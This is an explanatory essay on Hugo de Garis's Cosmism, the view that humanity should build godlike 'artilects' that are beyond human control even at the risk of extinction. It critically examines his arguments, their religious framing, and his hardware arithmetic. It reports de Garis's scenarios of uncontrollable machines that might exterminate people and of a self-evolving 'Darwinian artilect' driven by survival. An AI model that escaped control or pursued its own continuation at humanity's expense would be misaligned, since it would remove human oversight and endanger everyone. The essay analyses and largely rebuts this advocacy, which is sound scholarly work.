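# Hugo de Garis's Cosmism: the belief that humanity should build godlike machines even at the risk of extinction

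## Who Hugo de Garis is and what he means by artilects, Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent about two decades trying to build artificial brains, gave the name Cosmism to the view that humanity should create machines vastly more intelligent than itself, even though they might exterminate it. Cosmists accept this risk, without wishing for extinction, because they believe that never building such machines would be the greater loss. De Garis expected Cosmism to win millions of adherents, provoke an equally determined opposition, and lead to a war late in the 21st century that would kill billions.

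### From physics to brain building

Born in Sydney in 1947, de Garis took his first degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He writes in *The Artilect War* (2001) that he avoided conscription for the Vietnam War with the help of an antiwar psychiatrist's letter and soon afterwards took a boat to England. He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, then moved to Brussels and worked in the computer industry, which bored him. *Hugo de Garis*, an undated profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, says he also worked early on with the quantum physicist David Bohm. At forty he went back to university, and he received a doctorate in artificial intelligence and artificial life from Brussels. The Krasnow Institute, a research centre at George Mason University that hosted him as a speaker, dates the doctorate to 1991, but other accounts say 1992.

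The rest of his career grew out of the thesis. He went to Japan in 1992 and a year later joined a laboratory near Kyoto belonging to ATR, a telecommunications research institute, where he announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. He left at the end of 1999 for Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt in 2001. When the deadline arrived that year, he had a remarkable computer, built for the purpose, but, as he admitted in the manuscript, no artificial brain. He worked at Utah State University until 2006, then held chairs at Wuhan and Xiamen in China, where a grant of three million yuan paid for a "China-Brain Project" from 2008. He retired in late 2010.

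In the 1980s de Garis campaigned as a "masculist" to free men from the role of breadwinner, and by his own count appeared in the media more than 150 times. De Garis writes that this period taught him he could push a new ideology to the press, and he names Cosmism as the next one. He invented a vocabulary for the masculist cause, and his later work also uses striking labels, such as "artilect", "Terran" and "gigadeath".

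### Evolutionary engineering

De Garis's hopes for artificial brains and his fear of them both rest on a technique he calls evolutionary engineering, in which a system is built by repeated mutation, testing and selection, without anyone needing to understand how the result works. His first success with it was getting a pair of stick legs, four lines on a computer screen, to walk.

He controlled the legs with a neural network, a set of simulated brain cells that pass signals to one another. Each of the 16 cells was connected to every cell, including itself, for a total of 256 connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly a signal gets through, and de Garis wrote each weight as 8 binary digits. So a string of 256 × 8 = 2,048 zeros and ones describes one complete network.

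The computer starts with, say, a hundred random strings. It builds the network that each string describes, uses the network's output signals to set the angles of the legs, and measures how far the legs travel in a given time. It discards the strings whose legs barely move and copies the better ones, occasionally flipping a digit or splicing two parents together. Most of these changes do harm, but occasionally one helps, and its descendants gradually take over the population. After some hundreds of rounds, the legs walk fairly well without anyone having specified how they should move.

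He and the engineer Michael Korkin moved this procedure from software into electronic circuits. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, describe a machine that evolves a small network, or module, in about a second. They planned to join up to 64,000 of these modules into a brain for a robot kitten. People still had to decide what each module was for and how the modules would connect, but they did not have to understand how a module worked inside. De Garis and Korkin present this as the method's great attraction, because it produces circuits too complex for any engineer to design. In the glossary of his manuscript, de Garis calls the principle "complexity independence". Selection depends only on performance, so the thing selected can be of any complexity. Perhaps, then, people could evolve something comparable to a human brain even though nobody can design one.

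The fear follows from the same fact, because a builder who cannot read the mechanism can only test it, and tests reveal little about conditions nobody thought to try. An opaque kitten brain that does only tasks chosen by humans poses little danger. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) worries instead about a machine clever enough to run the experiments on itself, which he calls the "Darwinian artilect". Such a machine needs some standard for deciding which changes to keep, and he thinks the only one available may be survival, as in biology. Its attitude towards people might then change without anyone, including the machine, intending it. This argument rests on uncertainty and gives no probability. It does not depend much on genetic algorithms either, since today's large neural networks are trained differently but their makers also know them mainly through testing.

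### The vocabulary

"Artilect" is short for "artificial intellect". De Garis "apparently" coined the term, according to World Wide Words, a website on the English language. In the 2001 manuscript it means a machine of godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. This figure rests on de Garis's estimate of how many bits a machine could store and switch if each atom held one, and intelligence may not increase in proportion to that capacity.

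In the earlier essay, de Garis grants that engineers will build machines that show real intelligence yet remain totally obedient, but he says these are not artilects in his sense of the word. Being beyond human control is therefore part of the definition, so "yes, but safely" cannot be an answer to the question "should humanity build artilects?" In the manuscript he uses the word more loosely and describes early artilects that clean houses and teach children, but when he discusses whether humanity should build artilects, he means the uncontrollable kind.

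De Garis calls this decision the question of species dominance, meaning whether humans or artilects should be the leading species. He expects it to divide people in the 21st century as the question of who should own capital divided them in the 20th. He defines the camps by how they answer it.

A Cosmist favours building artilects. De Garis insists that this means accepting that they may wipe out humanity, including one's own grandchildren, because no one could control them. He thinks many Cosmists will hold their view with something like religious feeling. A Terran opposes building artilects, believing that the risk to humanity should stay at zero and that only never building them keeps it there. Terrans don't oppose computers in general. The ban they want, as the manuscript's glossary defines it, applies to artilects "beyond a certain intelligence level", which still allows many useful machines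 below that level.

A Cyborgist wants to become an artilect by adding machine parts to their own brain. In his texts up to 2008, de Garis used "Cyborg" for both the person who wants this change and the being that results from it.

The artilect war is the war de Garis expects between Cosmists and Terrans, and "gigadeath" is his word for deaths in the billions. Both sides are human. He uses a separate term, "species dominance war", for a war between humans and the machines, which he thinks humanity would have no chance of winning. The Terrans would fight the Cosmists to prevent that war.

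De Garis gives two different explanations for the names "Cosmist" and "Terran", twelve years apart. In the essay written in 1989, the Cosmists are named after where the machines will go. De Garis reasons that sufficiently evolved artilects will hardly want to stay on "this provincial little planet" when there are a trillion trillion stars to choose from. The Cosmists' opponents, whom he mostly calls "Terras" at this stage, want to remain dominant on the Earth. By 2001 the names describe people's outlooks. The Cosmist sees the big picture, in which one species on one planet counts for very little, while the Terran is "inward looking". Neither word is neutral, and the terminology seems to favour the Cosmists, since a Terran would hardly choose a name that makes the wish to keep one's children alive sound like a lack of imagination.

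### How the idea developed

The scheme took nearly twenty years to reach its familiar form. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article in *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) raised the question of the dominant species with his professional colleagues. He predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons, and that within two, researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He set out rival scenarios and asked for a world conference on what he already called the "artilect debate".

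In the companion essay, written in May 1989 and published the following year in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*, de Garis names the two camps and foresees a conflict between them on a planetary and military scale. He describes Cosmists there as people who favour letting artilects evolve as they wish, which is slightly different from wanting to build them. He again asks whether humanity might have a moral duty to start the next phase of evolution, but does not answer. As a possible way out of the conflict, he suggests that whole populations of Cosmist scientists could move to a distant planet, build their artilects there and take the consequences. But he adds that Terran politicians might find even this too dangerous, because the artilects could come back.

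By 1997 de Garis expected war even if the Cosmists left Earth. *Wired* interviewed him that August, and Hal Finney, a cryptographer interested in such futures, summarised the interview for an internet discussion in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997). In his summary, the Cosmists flee into space to build their machines, the Terrans pursue them to destroy them, and the Cosmists have to arm themselves as fast as they can. Finney compares this with the forecast of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected AIs to develop in space but thought they would leave the Earth alone for a time. De Garis's forecast was more violent than Moravec's, and in it humans started the violence.

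The 2001 manuscript developed the forecast into a system, with a chapter each on the Cosmists and the Terrans, others on the war and the era after it, and a glossary of several dozen terms. In it, de Garis declares himself a Cosmist at heart, though with very mixed feelings, after about ten years of presenting both sides. The manuscript is labelled a "second version" and seems to date from a time when he was changing jobs, since the title page gives his address in Utah but the text still refers to his present laboratory in Brussels. His timetable had also slipped a little. In 1989 he had predicted that the choice would arrive in 20 to 50 years, but now he thought that true artilects would not come within the 30 or 40 years he had left to live.

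In the manuscript's introduction, de Garis rejects Cyborgs as a solution to the conflict. He reports that some people think it would disappear if human beings became artilects themselves, but he finds this naive because it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He argues that a piece of advanced computing matter no bigger than a grain of sugar could outdo the brain trillions of times over, so a Terran would see a person carrying one as an "artilect in human disguise". In the glossary, he cannot decide whether early Cyborgs form a third category or a subgroup of the Cosmists.

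ETC Publications published the book in 2005, with a long subtitle that begins *Cosmists vs. Terrans* and describes the dispute over building such machines as bitter. Sentences quoted from the 2001 manuscript may not appear in the printed book.

De Garis added the Cyborgs to his scheme as a third camp in *The Artilect War* (2008), a paper that condenses his book into a few pages. He presented it that March in Memphis, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The abstract lists "3 major camps", and the paper has a section of arguments for the Cyborgs, as it does for the other two. The Cyborgs want to experience godlike intelligence from the inside, and some of them hope to make the quarrel between the other camps unnecessary. De Garis is less definite in the body of the paper, where humanity splits into two groups, "arguably three" in one place and "possibly three" in another.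 The war is still between Cosmists and Terrans, and the Cyborgs have no side of their own in it, though the Terrans count them as enemies.

### The other cosmism

Outside the literature on AI, "cosmism" more often refers to Russian cosmism, a philosophical and cultural movement of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, taught that humanity's common task was to conquer death by science and bring back to life everyone who had ever died, with other planets to house them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), who worked out much of the theory of rocket flight, wanted humanity to spread through space and perfect itself there. Like de Garis, the Russian cosmists saw the Earth as a starting point and evolution as something to direct, and they gave science work that used to belong to religion. But Fyodorov wanted to save every human being, including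 the dead, whereas de Garis's Cosmists would risk everyone alive to build a successor that is not human. Tsiolkovsky is closer to de Garis, since he imagined advanced beings painlessly clearing away lower forms of life, but he hoped those beings would be our own descendants, not machines. De Garis probably didn't borrow from either of them. His 1990 essay derives the name from the artilects' departure into the cosmos, and it cites works on computing, AI and the brain, but no Russian cosmists. In his 2001 glossary he marks the terms he did not coin with an asterisk, and "Cosmist" has none, so he plainly believed the word was his, though he may have picked it up somewhere and forgotten.

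## Why building artilects is called a duty and a religion

The idea of a duty to build artilects first appears in de Garis's 1989 essay, which leaves open whether humanity has a "moral duty" to begin evolution's next phase. He imagines that a skeleton world government has banned or suspended artilect development, then asks whether the ban should last forever and whether leaving this power unused would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. The possible crime is never building artilects, so a pause of a century, or even a thousand years, would not obviously be one.

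In the summary chapter of his manuscript, de Garis writes that Cosmists will feel a duty to serve as a stepping stone to the next dominant species. When he speaks for himself, he usually calls a future without artilects a "cosmic tragedy". In his February 2001 essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he ranks human extinction as a smaller loss than that future. He admits that this sounds monstrous and says that, in human terms, it is.

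A crime needs someone who does wrong, while a tragedy needs only a loss. The end of the dinosaurs may have been a tragedy, and it was nobody's crime. So even if a universe without artilects would be tragic, a Cosmist still has to show that people must prevent the tragedy at the risk of everyone's life. De Garis knows that the mere ability to build artilects does not settle this, since he ends his chapter on technology with the remark "Can does not imply ought". He never sets out the whole argument in steps, but it seems to run like this:

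1. Humanity will be able to build artilects this century.
2. Artilects would be, or would create, something far more valuable than anything human.
3. Never building them would therefore be a greater loss than human extinction.
4. People ought to prevent the greater loss, even if they have to risk the lesser one.
5. So humanity ought to build artilects and accept the risk.

The manuscript's chapter on the Cosmists contains six arguments. Two concern economic and military momentum, which de Garis thinks will favour the Cosmists whether or not anyone argues for their cause. The other four, which he calls active, are the "big picture", the "scientific religion", "building artilect gods" and "human striving". In these four, he mostly tries to make artilects look valuable and human beings look small, and he does not directly defend the rule that people should risk the lesser loss to prevent the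 greater.

### The visitor and the bacteria

De Garis explains why he is a Cosmist at heart with a story about an extraterrestrial with godlike technology that visits the Earth three billion years ago and finds only single-celled bacteria. It alters their DNA so that none of their descendants can ever become multicellular. There will never be plants, animals or people, and no Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy and clearly expects the reader to say yes. He grants that the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", which those creatures ate in enormous numbers. He argues that if artilects wipe out billions of people, they may likewise produce their own equivalent of the Ninth, though humans are too limited to recognise it, just as a mouse could not study general relativity.

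Most people feel that the visitor in the story has done something bad, even though no creature alive at the time lost anything it could have missed. So they seem to accept that preventing a valuable future can be bad even when it harms nobody. A Terran who believes that only harm to existing people counts has to explain why this reaction is mistaken.

As a model of building artilects, however, the story leaves out most of the harm. Multicellular life did not wipe out bacteria, which still outweigh all of Earth's animals many times over and live in every human gut by the trillions. As far as anyone knows, the bacteria that larger creatures ate had no experiences or plans to lose. To match the human case, the bacteria would have to be thinking beings with children, and the newcomers would have to be able to kill them all. Many people would then probably hesitate to blame the visitor.

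The visitor also differs from the Terrans. It gives up nothing and closes off a future for others, whereas people who decline to build artilects are avoiding something that may kill them. De Garis stipulates that the visitor's change is permanent, but people could lift a ban on artilects later if they learned more about what artilects would be like.

De Garis is asking people to judge a story whose outcome they benefit from. If the visitor had succeeded, nobody would have existed to miss Beethoven. A Cosmist can fairly answer that people with a stake in the question may still be right, and that a world with music really is better than a world of bacteria. But people can say this because they have heard music, and de Garis tells them they could never judge the works of artilects in the same way. If humans are too limited to recognise what artilects would create, they have no grounds for calling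 it valuable, let alone worth billions of deaths.

The obvious way to repair the argument is to extrapolate from the past. Relativity is an achievement even though mice cannot understand it. Larger minds have so far brought goods that smaller ones could not have imagined, so much larger minds will probably bring more. This gives some reason for hope, but the evidence comes from a single line of descent, judged by humans, its latest members. The minds in that line also had feelings, and nobody knows whether artilects would. De Garis thinks that engineers who copied the brain closely enough would get a conscious machine. He also expects artilects to redesign themselves beyond human understanding, and when he asks what they will think about, he answers "God knows!" When he makes the Terrans' case, he uses the same ignorance to show that nobody can rule out extermination. It is also possible,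 for all anyone knows, that artilects would feel nothing, or would spend billions of years on something pointless or cruel.

The story also doesn't establish a duty to build artilects. Even if the visitor was wrong to interfere, it doesn't follow that the bacteria had a duty to Beethoven to evolve.

### The big picture

De Garis's first argument, which he considers the strongest, is about human insignificance. A human life lasts about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old. The Sun is one of some 200 billion stars in a galaxy that is one of billions, and there may be many other universes. He concludes that human beings have no significance on this scale, and that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if they disappeared. He argues that artilects could play a part on this scale because they would be immortal, could leave the Earth, and would have billions of years to find out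 how nature works. He thinks it almost certain that countless other civilisations have already built them. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of life elsewhere in the galaxy if it is common, and de Garis answers that artilects may be all around us but take as little interest in us as we take in moss.

De Garis admits that the argument does not appeal to most people. He guesses that those it does appeal to will tend to be more intelligent and better educated, but even if he is right, that would not make the argument sound.

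The philosopher Thomas Nagel examined this kind of reasoning in "The Absurd" (1971). People often say that human life is absurd because it is short and we are small. Nagel replied that if a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd, and that we would be no less absurd if we filled the universe. If he is right, lifespan and size neither make artilects matter nor make people trivial. An artilect the size of an asteroid would not even be large by de Garis's standard. About 27 tenfold steps separate a human body from the visible universe, and an asteroid a few hundred kilometres across is only five steps up from the body.

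De Garis also imagines "femtolects", machines with parts a million times smaller than molecules, which would surpass artilects by as much as artilects would surpass us. He thinks artilects might go to war among themselves over whether to build them. If humans should risk extinction because artilects would be superior, artilects should do the same for femtolects, and femtolects for whatever could surpass them. Each species would then matter mainly as a step towards the next. A Cosmist could accept this, but it would be odd to call artilects the goal that makes humanity's sacrifice worthwhile if they had to sacrifice themselves in turn.

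In "Our Cosmic Insignificance" (2014), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane distinguishes value from significance. A thing's value is how much it is worth, while its significance depends on how it compares with everything else of worth. Empty space and dead rock have no value, so their vast extent does not make us less significant. If the Earth has the only intelligent life, Kahane argues, then human beings are immensely significant on the cosmic scale. They would be insignificant only if the universe contained a great deal of other valuable life.

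De Garis believes in the second kind of universe, the crowded one, but his view that never building artilects would be a tragedy fits an empty universe better. A crowded universe supports his contempt for humanity by making it insignificant in Kahane's sense, though it also makes the Earth's choice insignificant. If countless civilisations have already built artilects, the cosmos loses almost nothing when one planet abstains. In an empty universe, the Earth's artilects might be the only ones ever to exist, so never building them could be a cosmic loss. But human beings would then be the most significant creatures in existence, and risking them would be correspondingly grave.

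A Cosmist might reply that an artilect would be just as valuable no matter how many others existed. This seems right, but the same is true of a human being, so the number of stars and civilisations is irrelevant to the argument.

The universe's indifference to human extinction does not support building artilects either, since the universe would be just as indifferent to their absence. Calling their absence a tragedy requires a standard, and the only standards available to de Garis are human ones, by which the death of everyone is about as bad as anything can be.

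### Human striving

De Garis's argument from striving begins with biology. He writes that apes and humans who explored their surroundings learned faster and were more likely to survive, so their descendants inherited a wish to go beyond what they know. People spread from Africa across the continents, sailed the oceans and landed on the Moon. He asks whether people will be able to resist building artilects once it becomes possible, or whether they will have to do it, as Edmund Hillary had to climb Everest.

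He also argues that boredom will give humanity a reason to build artilects. He expects economic growth to make the whole planet affluent, a common language to help bring about a world government, and the money now spent on weapons to go towards raising living standards. He predicts that a "global ennui" will then set in and humanity will need a great new goal. Building artilects would suit its skills and affect everyone. If the Terrans prevail, he expects many people to be frustrated and idle.

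Most of this is prediction. De Garis thinks it will be "almost impossible not to go Cosmist". But if people can't help building artilects, there is no use in telling them they ought to, and if they can help it, the urge to build is not in itself a reason to do so. David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that statements about what is do not, by themselves, establish what ought to be. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made a similar point about evolution in an 1893 Oxford lecture, arguing that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process instead of imitating it.

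Evolution gave people other drives besides curiosity. In his chapter on the Terrans, de Garis says that humans probably evolved a fear of anything suddenly unfamiliar, and he expects this fear to turn them against artilects. He treats the fear as irrational, yet he counts curiosity, which also evolved, as a reason to build them. If having evolved justified curiosity, it would justify the fear too.

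The examples are not much like the case they are meant to support. Hillary risked his own life and those of companions who had chosen to climb with him. De Garis also mentions the person who discovered that arsenic is poisonous, and says the neighbours learned from the death. Trial and error works because some people survive to learn from the error, but nobody would be left to learn if artilects exterminated humanity.

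De Garis often speaks as if evolution were a ladder with artilects on the next rung, and as if banning them would "freeze" it at the human level. But natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in its surroundings, whether or not it is intelligent, which is why bacteria still flourish. Nor would a ban freeze human evolution, since people would go on changing, perhaps with the help of the genetic engineering he discusses at length. And even if life did tend towards greater intelligence, that would not oblige anyone to build artilects.

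A Cosmist would do better to drop evolution and argue from value alone. Most people accept that they have some duty to do a great good when nobody else can do it. They admire parents who give up their own lives for their children, and de Garis says that he would treat an artilect as his child. If artilects would have lives incomparably richer than ours, a Cosmist can fairly ask what entitles one species to prevent them from existing just to stay dominant. The love of exploration would then serve only as evidence that people value some things above safety, and a Terran who puts survival above everything would struggle to explain what makes survival worthwhile.

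This is probably the best case for a duty, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes that artilects would have good lives, which nobody is in a position to know. It also stretches the duty to do good much further than usual, since few people think this duty permits risking other people's lives without their consent. Strict consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, can allow such a risk when the gain is large enough, but they would still need to know how likely each outcome is and how much an artilect is worth in human lives.

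### A scientist's religion

De Garis regards traditional religions with what he calls the cynical disdain of a scientist, and dismisses virgin births, miracles and life after death as superstition. But religion interested him more as he grew older. When he wrote the manuscript, he was in his fifties, his second wife had died about a year before, and he was losing friends in their sixties. He had read that nearly all of the world's 5,000 to 10,000 cultures had invented gods, and concluded that the need for them must be strong. He felt this need himself but had nothing he could believe in to satisfy it. He writes that he was deeply moved when it occurred to him that Cosmism could be a "scientific religion".

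De Garis hopes that technology will spread the awe he feels when he looks at pictures of galaxies. He imagines a future viewer that would project the Andromeda galaxy in three dimensions into a living room, then zoom in on a star, a planet, a couple having a picnic and finally a quark inside the man's hand. Such images would produce "space consciousness", an overwhelming sense of the size of the universe and the smallness of human concerns.

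In one passage, de Garis reasons from the fear of death to building an artilect. He would like to be immortal, and believes that biologists could rewrite the molecular program that makes people die. He would then also like to be 10 per cent more intelligent, to enjoy string theory with less effort, and perhaps another 10 per cent, to feel the awe that Einstein felt. He sees no reason to stop at human levels. But if he became an artilect the size of an asteroid, the new capacity would overwhelm his old self, which would, in a sense, die. He concludes that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his offspring. His wish to escape death has become a wish to leave something behind, and he compares the artilect to a pharaoh's pyramid.

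"Building artilect gods" is the argument that artilect offspring would be attractive enough to justify any means. An artilect could enclose a star in a shell to absorb all its energy, turn one chemical element into another inside its own body, and process information vastly faster than all of humanity. De Garis calls such a being an object of worship for someone who builds brains for a living. The Cosmists would be "god builders", and he hopes to be the prophet of this dream. He cites early Islam as a precedent. In his account, it gave the Arabs a purpose and the energy to conquer north Africa. He expects Cosmism to generate fanaticism too.

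As gods, artilects would have knowledge, power and endless life, but they would not necessarily be good. Jews, Christians and Muslims generally think that God deserves worship at least partly for being good, whereas de Garis insists that artilects might care no more about people than people care about mosquitoes. He says his feeling is about more than power and is a longing to go far beyond human limits, and there is no reason to doubt him. But awe is a poor guide to what one should make. A volcano also inspires awe, but that is no reason to create one next to a city. De Garis is also pleased that his religion is compatible with science, but this shows at most that physics allows artilects to exist, not that they would deserve worship.

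When a correspondent asked de Garis what possible benefit could justify the risk to humanity, he cited the religious pull of creating godlike creatures, the creation of the next dominant species, a religion that scientists can accept, and the hunger many people feel to work on the "big things". All of these except the new species itself are satisfactions for Cosmists. They explain why someone would want to build artilects, but are unlikely to persuade anyone who expects to be killed by one.

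Cosmism resembles a religion in many respects. It offers awe, something to worship, a prophet, and a purpose that outlasts the believer's own life. It also has a great sin, "deicide", which the Terrans commit by refusing to build gods. The Cosmists therefore see the Terrans as "deicidal monsters", while the Terrans see them as species-killing monsters. "Deicide" is a misleading word for this refusal, because an artilect that nobody builds was never alive to be killed.

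Cosmism lacks other familiar parts of religion. De Garis claims no revelation and gives only arguments that anyone can examine. His gods do not yet exist, so they cannot hear prayers or forgive anyone. He prescribes no rites, and the manuscript describes no church, though other people have since founded churches devoted to AI. Above all, Cosmism promises believers no afterlife. In de Garis's glossary, Cyborgs turn into artilects while Cosmists remain human, so a devout Cosmist would work for beings that he might never meet and that might kill his grandchildren.

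On Nagel's account, it is doubtful that such work can give a life meaning. He imagined people learning that another species had bred them for food. They would have a part in a larger plan, but this would not make their lives meaningful, because they would know nothing about the significance of the other species and would have no reason to adopt its purpose. The second reason does not apply to Cosmists, who choose their purpose, but the first does, because they have chosen to serve beings whose lives, de Garis says, no human could understand.

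### Geraci's apocalyptic reading

Cosmism has also interested scholars of religion, chiefly Robert Geraci of Manhattan College. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) writes that early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism had three main elements: alienation within the world, a desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they could live there in purified bodies. He finds the same elements in popular books about robots, mainly those by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both expect people to "upload" their minds by copying them into machines and live forever.

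In a later article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds de Garis to the movement's supporting authors. He cites the printed edition of *The Artilect War* for de Garis's call for a new religion, his robotic gods, his unhappiness with the limits of biological life, and his belief that moving from biology to machines is morally good. Geraci also credits such writers with intellectual honesty about their spiritual claims, a description that fits de Garis.

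The fullest list of criteria comes from Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. They define Apocalyptic AI by four beliefs:

- The universe is divided between mind and body, and likewise between machine and biology.
- People are alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die.
- A glorious new world of computation will overcome this alienation.
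- Human beings will live in that world after uploading their minds.

De Garis appears in this article only in a note, as one of several minor contributors, and the 2001 manuscript meets the criteria unevenly. He expresses alienation throughout it, calling the Earth a prison and human lives petty. He presents the era of the artilects as a new world of computation, though he says people can barely guess what it would be like. The split between mind and body is much weaker. He describes living cells as machines, expects biology and engineering to merge, and wants to turn more matter into brains, whereas a true dualist would want to free the mind from matter.

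The fourth belief fits de Garis worst. He says that scanning might make some people immortal, but he associates this with the Cyborgs. In the ancient apocalypses, as Geraci describes them, God defeats evil and gives human beings glorified bodies in which to live in his kingdom. De Garis's Cosmists would build the kingdom for the artilects and might die as a result. Their victory is also uncertain, because the Terrans could destroy them first. Geraci mentions two authors who depart from the usual belief in uploading, one because he prefers cyborgs and the other because he is vague about it, but de Garis is arguably a larger exception than either.

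A broader definition works better. Geraci borrows one from the historian of religions David Chidester, who describes religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. De Garis does something very close to this when he places people between gods and mosquitoes and asks which they resemble more. Chidester also speaks of an "authentic fake", a set of practices that is fraudulent but still has real religious effects, such as forming communities and giving people a sense of transcendence. Geraci applies the phrase to transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. The phrase seems unfair to de Garis, who says openly that he is proposing a religion and why he wants one.

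Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil* describes a fuller belief system than de Garis's, with sacred books, a promise of salvation, practices mostly aimed at keeping a person alive until uploading becomes possible, and a worldview for judging science, religion and politics. De Garis provides a book and a worldview, but he does not promise his followers salvation, so they have no reason to adopt the practices.

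Cosmism's religious appeal helps explain why de Garis can present his case both as a dispassionate deduction from astronomy and as a matter of devotion. That appeal doesn't refute Cosmism, since a belief can satisfy religious needs and still be true.

### From artilects to a creator

The manuscript also hints at another kind of god. De Garis suggests that artilects might amuse themselves by making universes and watching them develop for billions of years, and that ours could be one artilect's toy. Ten years later, de Garis (2011) developed this aside into an argument in *From cosmism to deism*.

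De Garis begins with the physicist Alan Guth, who worked out a mathematical model of how someone might create a "baby universe". If a human being can conceive of this, he reasons, an artilect might be able to do it. Our universe is 13.7 billion years old and the Sun only about 5 billion, so intelligent life may have arisen around much older stars and built artilects long ago. Those artilects may have made universes, and an artilect in some other universe may have designed and created ours, which would make it a deity in that sense. He concludes that, since humanity will probably build artilects this century, scientists should take the idea of such a creator much more seriously.

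De Garis also supports this by arguing that the constants of physics seem finely tuned to allow matter and life, and that the laws of nature follow very advanced mathematics, as if a mathematician had designed them. He calls his position deism rather than theism because he finds the idea of a creator who cares about individual people ridiculous. As evidence he points to the 200 to 300 million people who died in the wars, genocides and purges of the last century. He adds that a creator interested in human beings would hardly have waited until the last thousandth of one per cent of the universe's history to produce them.

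The argument is weakest where it moves from building great minds to creating universes. Building artilects would prove that minds greater than ours are possible, but neither that nor Guth's model would prove that any mind can produce a universe. De Garis himself mentions another explanation of the finely tuned constants, that many universes exist and we naturally find ourselves in one that permits life. He also addresses the biologist Richard Dawkins's objection that a creator would have to be at least as complex as its creation and would need explaining in turn. De Garis replies that physicists were delighted to find layer beneath layer in matter, and that scientists should welcome a creator in the same spirit. This is a good reason to investigate the question, but it is not evidence that a creator exists. He concedes that the origin of the first creator would remain a mystery.

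Towards the end of the manuscript, de Garis imagines super-artilects who believe that the laws of physics were designed to bring artilects about, and that this is the purpose of the universe. He admits that the scenario is close to science fiction. Geraci cites a similar idea from the printed book. If it were true, the Cosmists would be carrying out a divine plan, and the creator might seem to provide what the argument for a duty lacked, someone who wants artilects to exist.

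De Garis does not make this argument in 2011, and it would not have helped him much. Nagel's example of people bred for food suggests that creatures have no duty to carry out their maker's plan unless they have some reason to share it. And if an artilect created our universe, at least one artilect already exists, so the cosmos would have a god even if humanity declined to build another.

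## The arithmetic that weighs humanity against an artilect

In the introduction to his manuscript, de Garis writes that to Cosmists one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. In his February 2001 essay, he gives his own figure of a trillion trillion trillion. If either figure were right, it would supply much of what the argument for a duty to build artilects lacks, since an artilect's value would outweigh almost any risk to humanity. He never derives these figures, but they appear alongside a long calculation about computer hardware, and he seems to think the hardware supports them.

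### From atoms to bit flips

The calculation begins with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. De Garis expected the doublings to continue until about 2020, when a single atom would store one bit, a zero or a one. An apple contains about 10²⁴ atoms (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), and he gives an asteroid-sized machine 10⁴⁰. He assumes that each atom can switch between zero and one in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. The machine's speed is then:

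10⁴⁰ bits × 10¹⁵ switches a second = 10⁵⁵ bit flips a second

For the human brain, he counts the synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and supposes that each handles about 10 bits a second:

10¹⁵ synapses × 10 bits a second = 10¹⁶ bit flips a second

Dividing one by the other gives 10³⁹. The essay has this ratio, but the manuscript mistakenly has 10⁴⁰. In the essay, de Garis mistakenly gives the asteroid only 10³⁶ atoms, too few to produce 10⁵⁵ flips. His 2008 paper lowers the asteroid's speed to 10⁵² and the ratio to 10³⁶ without explanation. None of this affects his argument much, because he would say the same things about a machine a billion times slower.

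De Garis also converts the speed into human lives. Eighty years is about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs some 2.5 × 10²⁵ bit flips in a lifetime, which he rounds to 10²⁵. An artilect could therefore process the equivalent of 10³⁰ lifetimes every second, or 4 × 10²⁹ without the rounding. This is its total output, and each life could take much longer than a second. De Garis expects electronic signals to make thought about a million times faster, and at that speed a life of eighty years would take 42 minutes.

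The forecast of one bit per atom by 2020 came true in the laboratory but not in commercial products. In 2017 IBM researchers announced that they had written a bit onto a single holmium atom and read it back, using a special microscope near absolute zero. A one-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail, on sale from 2019, stores 8 × 10¹² bits in something like 10²² atoms, or about a billion atoms per bit. A billion is about thirty doublings, so even if storage density kept doubling at the pace de Garis assumed, products that store one bit per atom would arrive thirty to sixty years late, though still in this century.

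His figure for the brain has held up better, although nobody knows how much of what happens at a synapse matters for thought. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 and judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

### Heat and distance

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Physics Today's *Nanoscale magnet tests the Landauer limit* (2016) puts the minimum at 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. De Garis wants his artilects to be quantum computers, but the limit would still apply. APS Physics reports that a team led by Mang Feng confirmed it in a fully quantum system. If the machine ran at room temperature and every flip erased a bit, its heat output would be 10⁵⁵ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ = 3 × 10³⁴ watts, nearly a hundred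 million times the output of the Sun.

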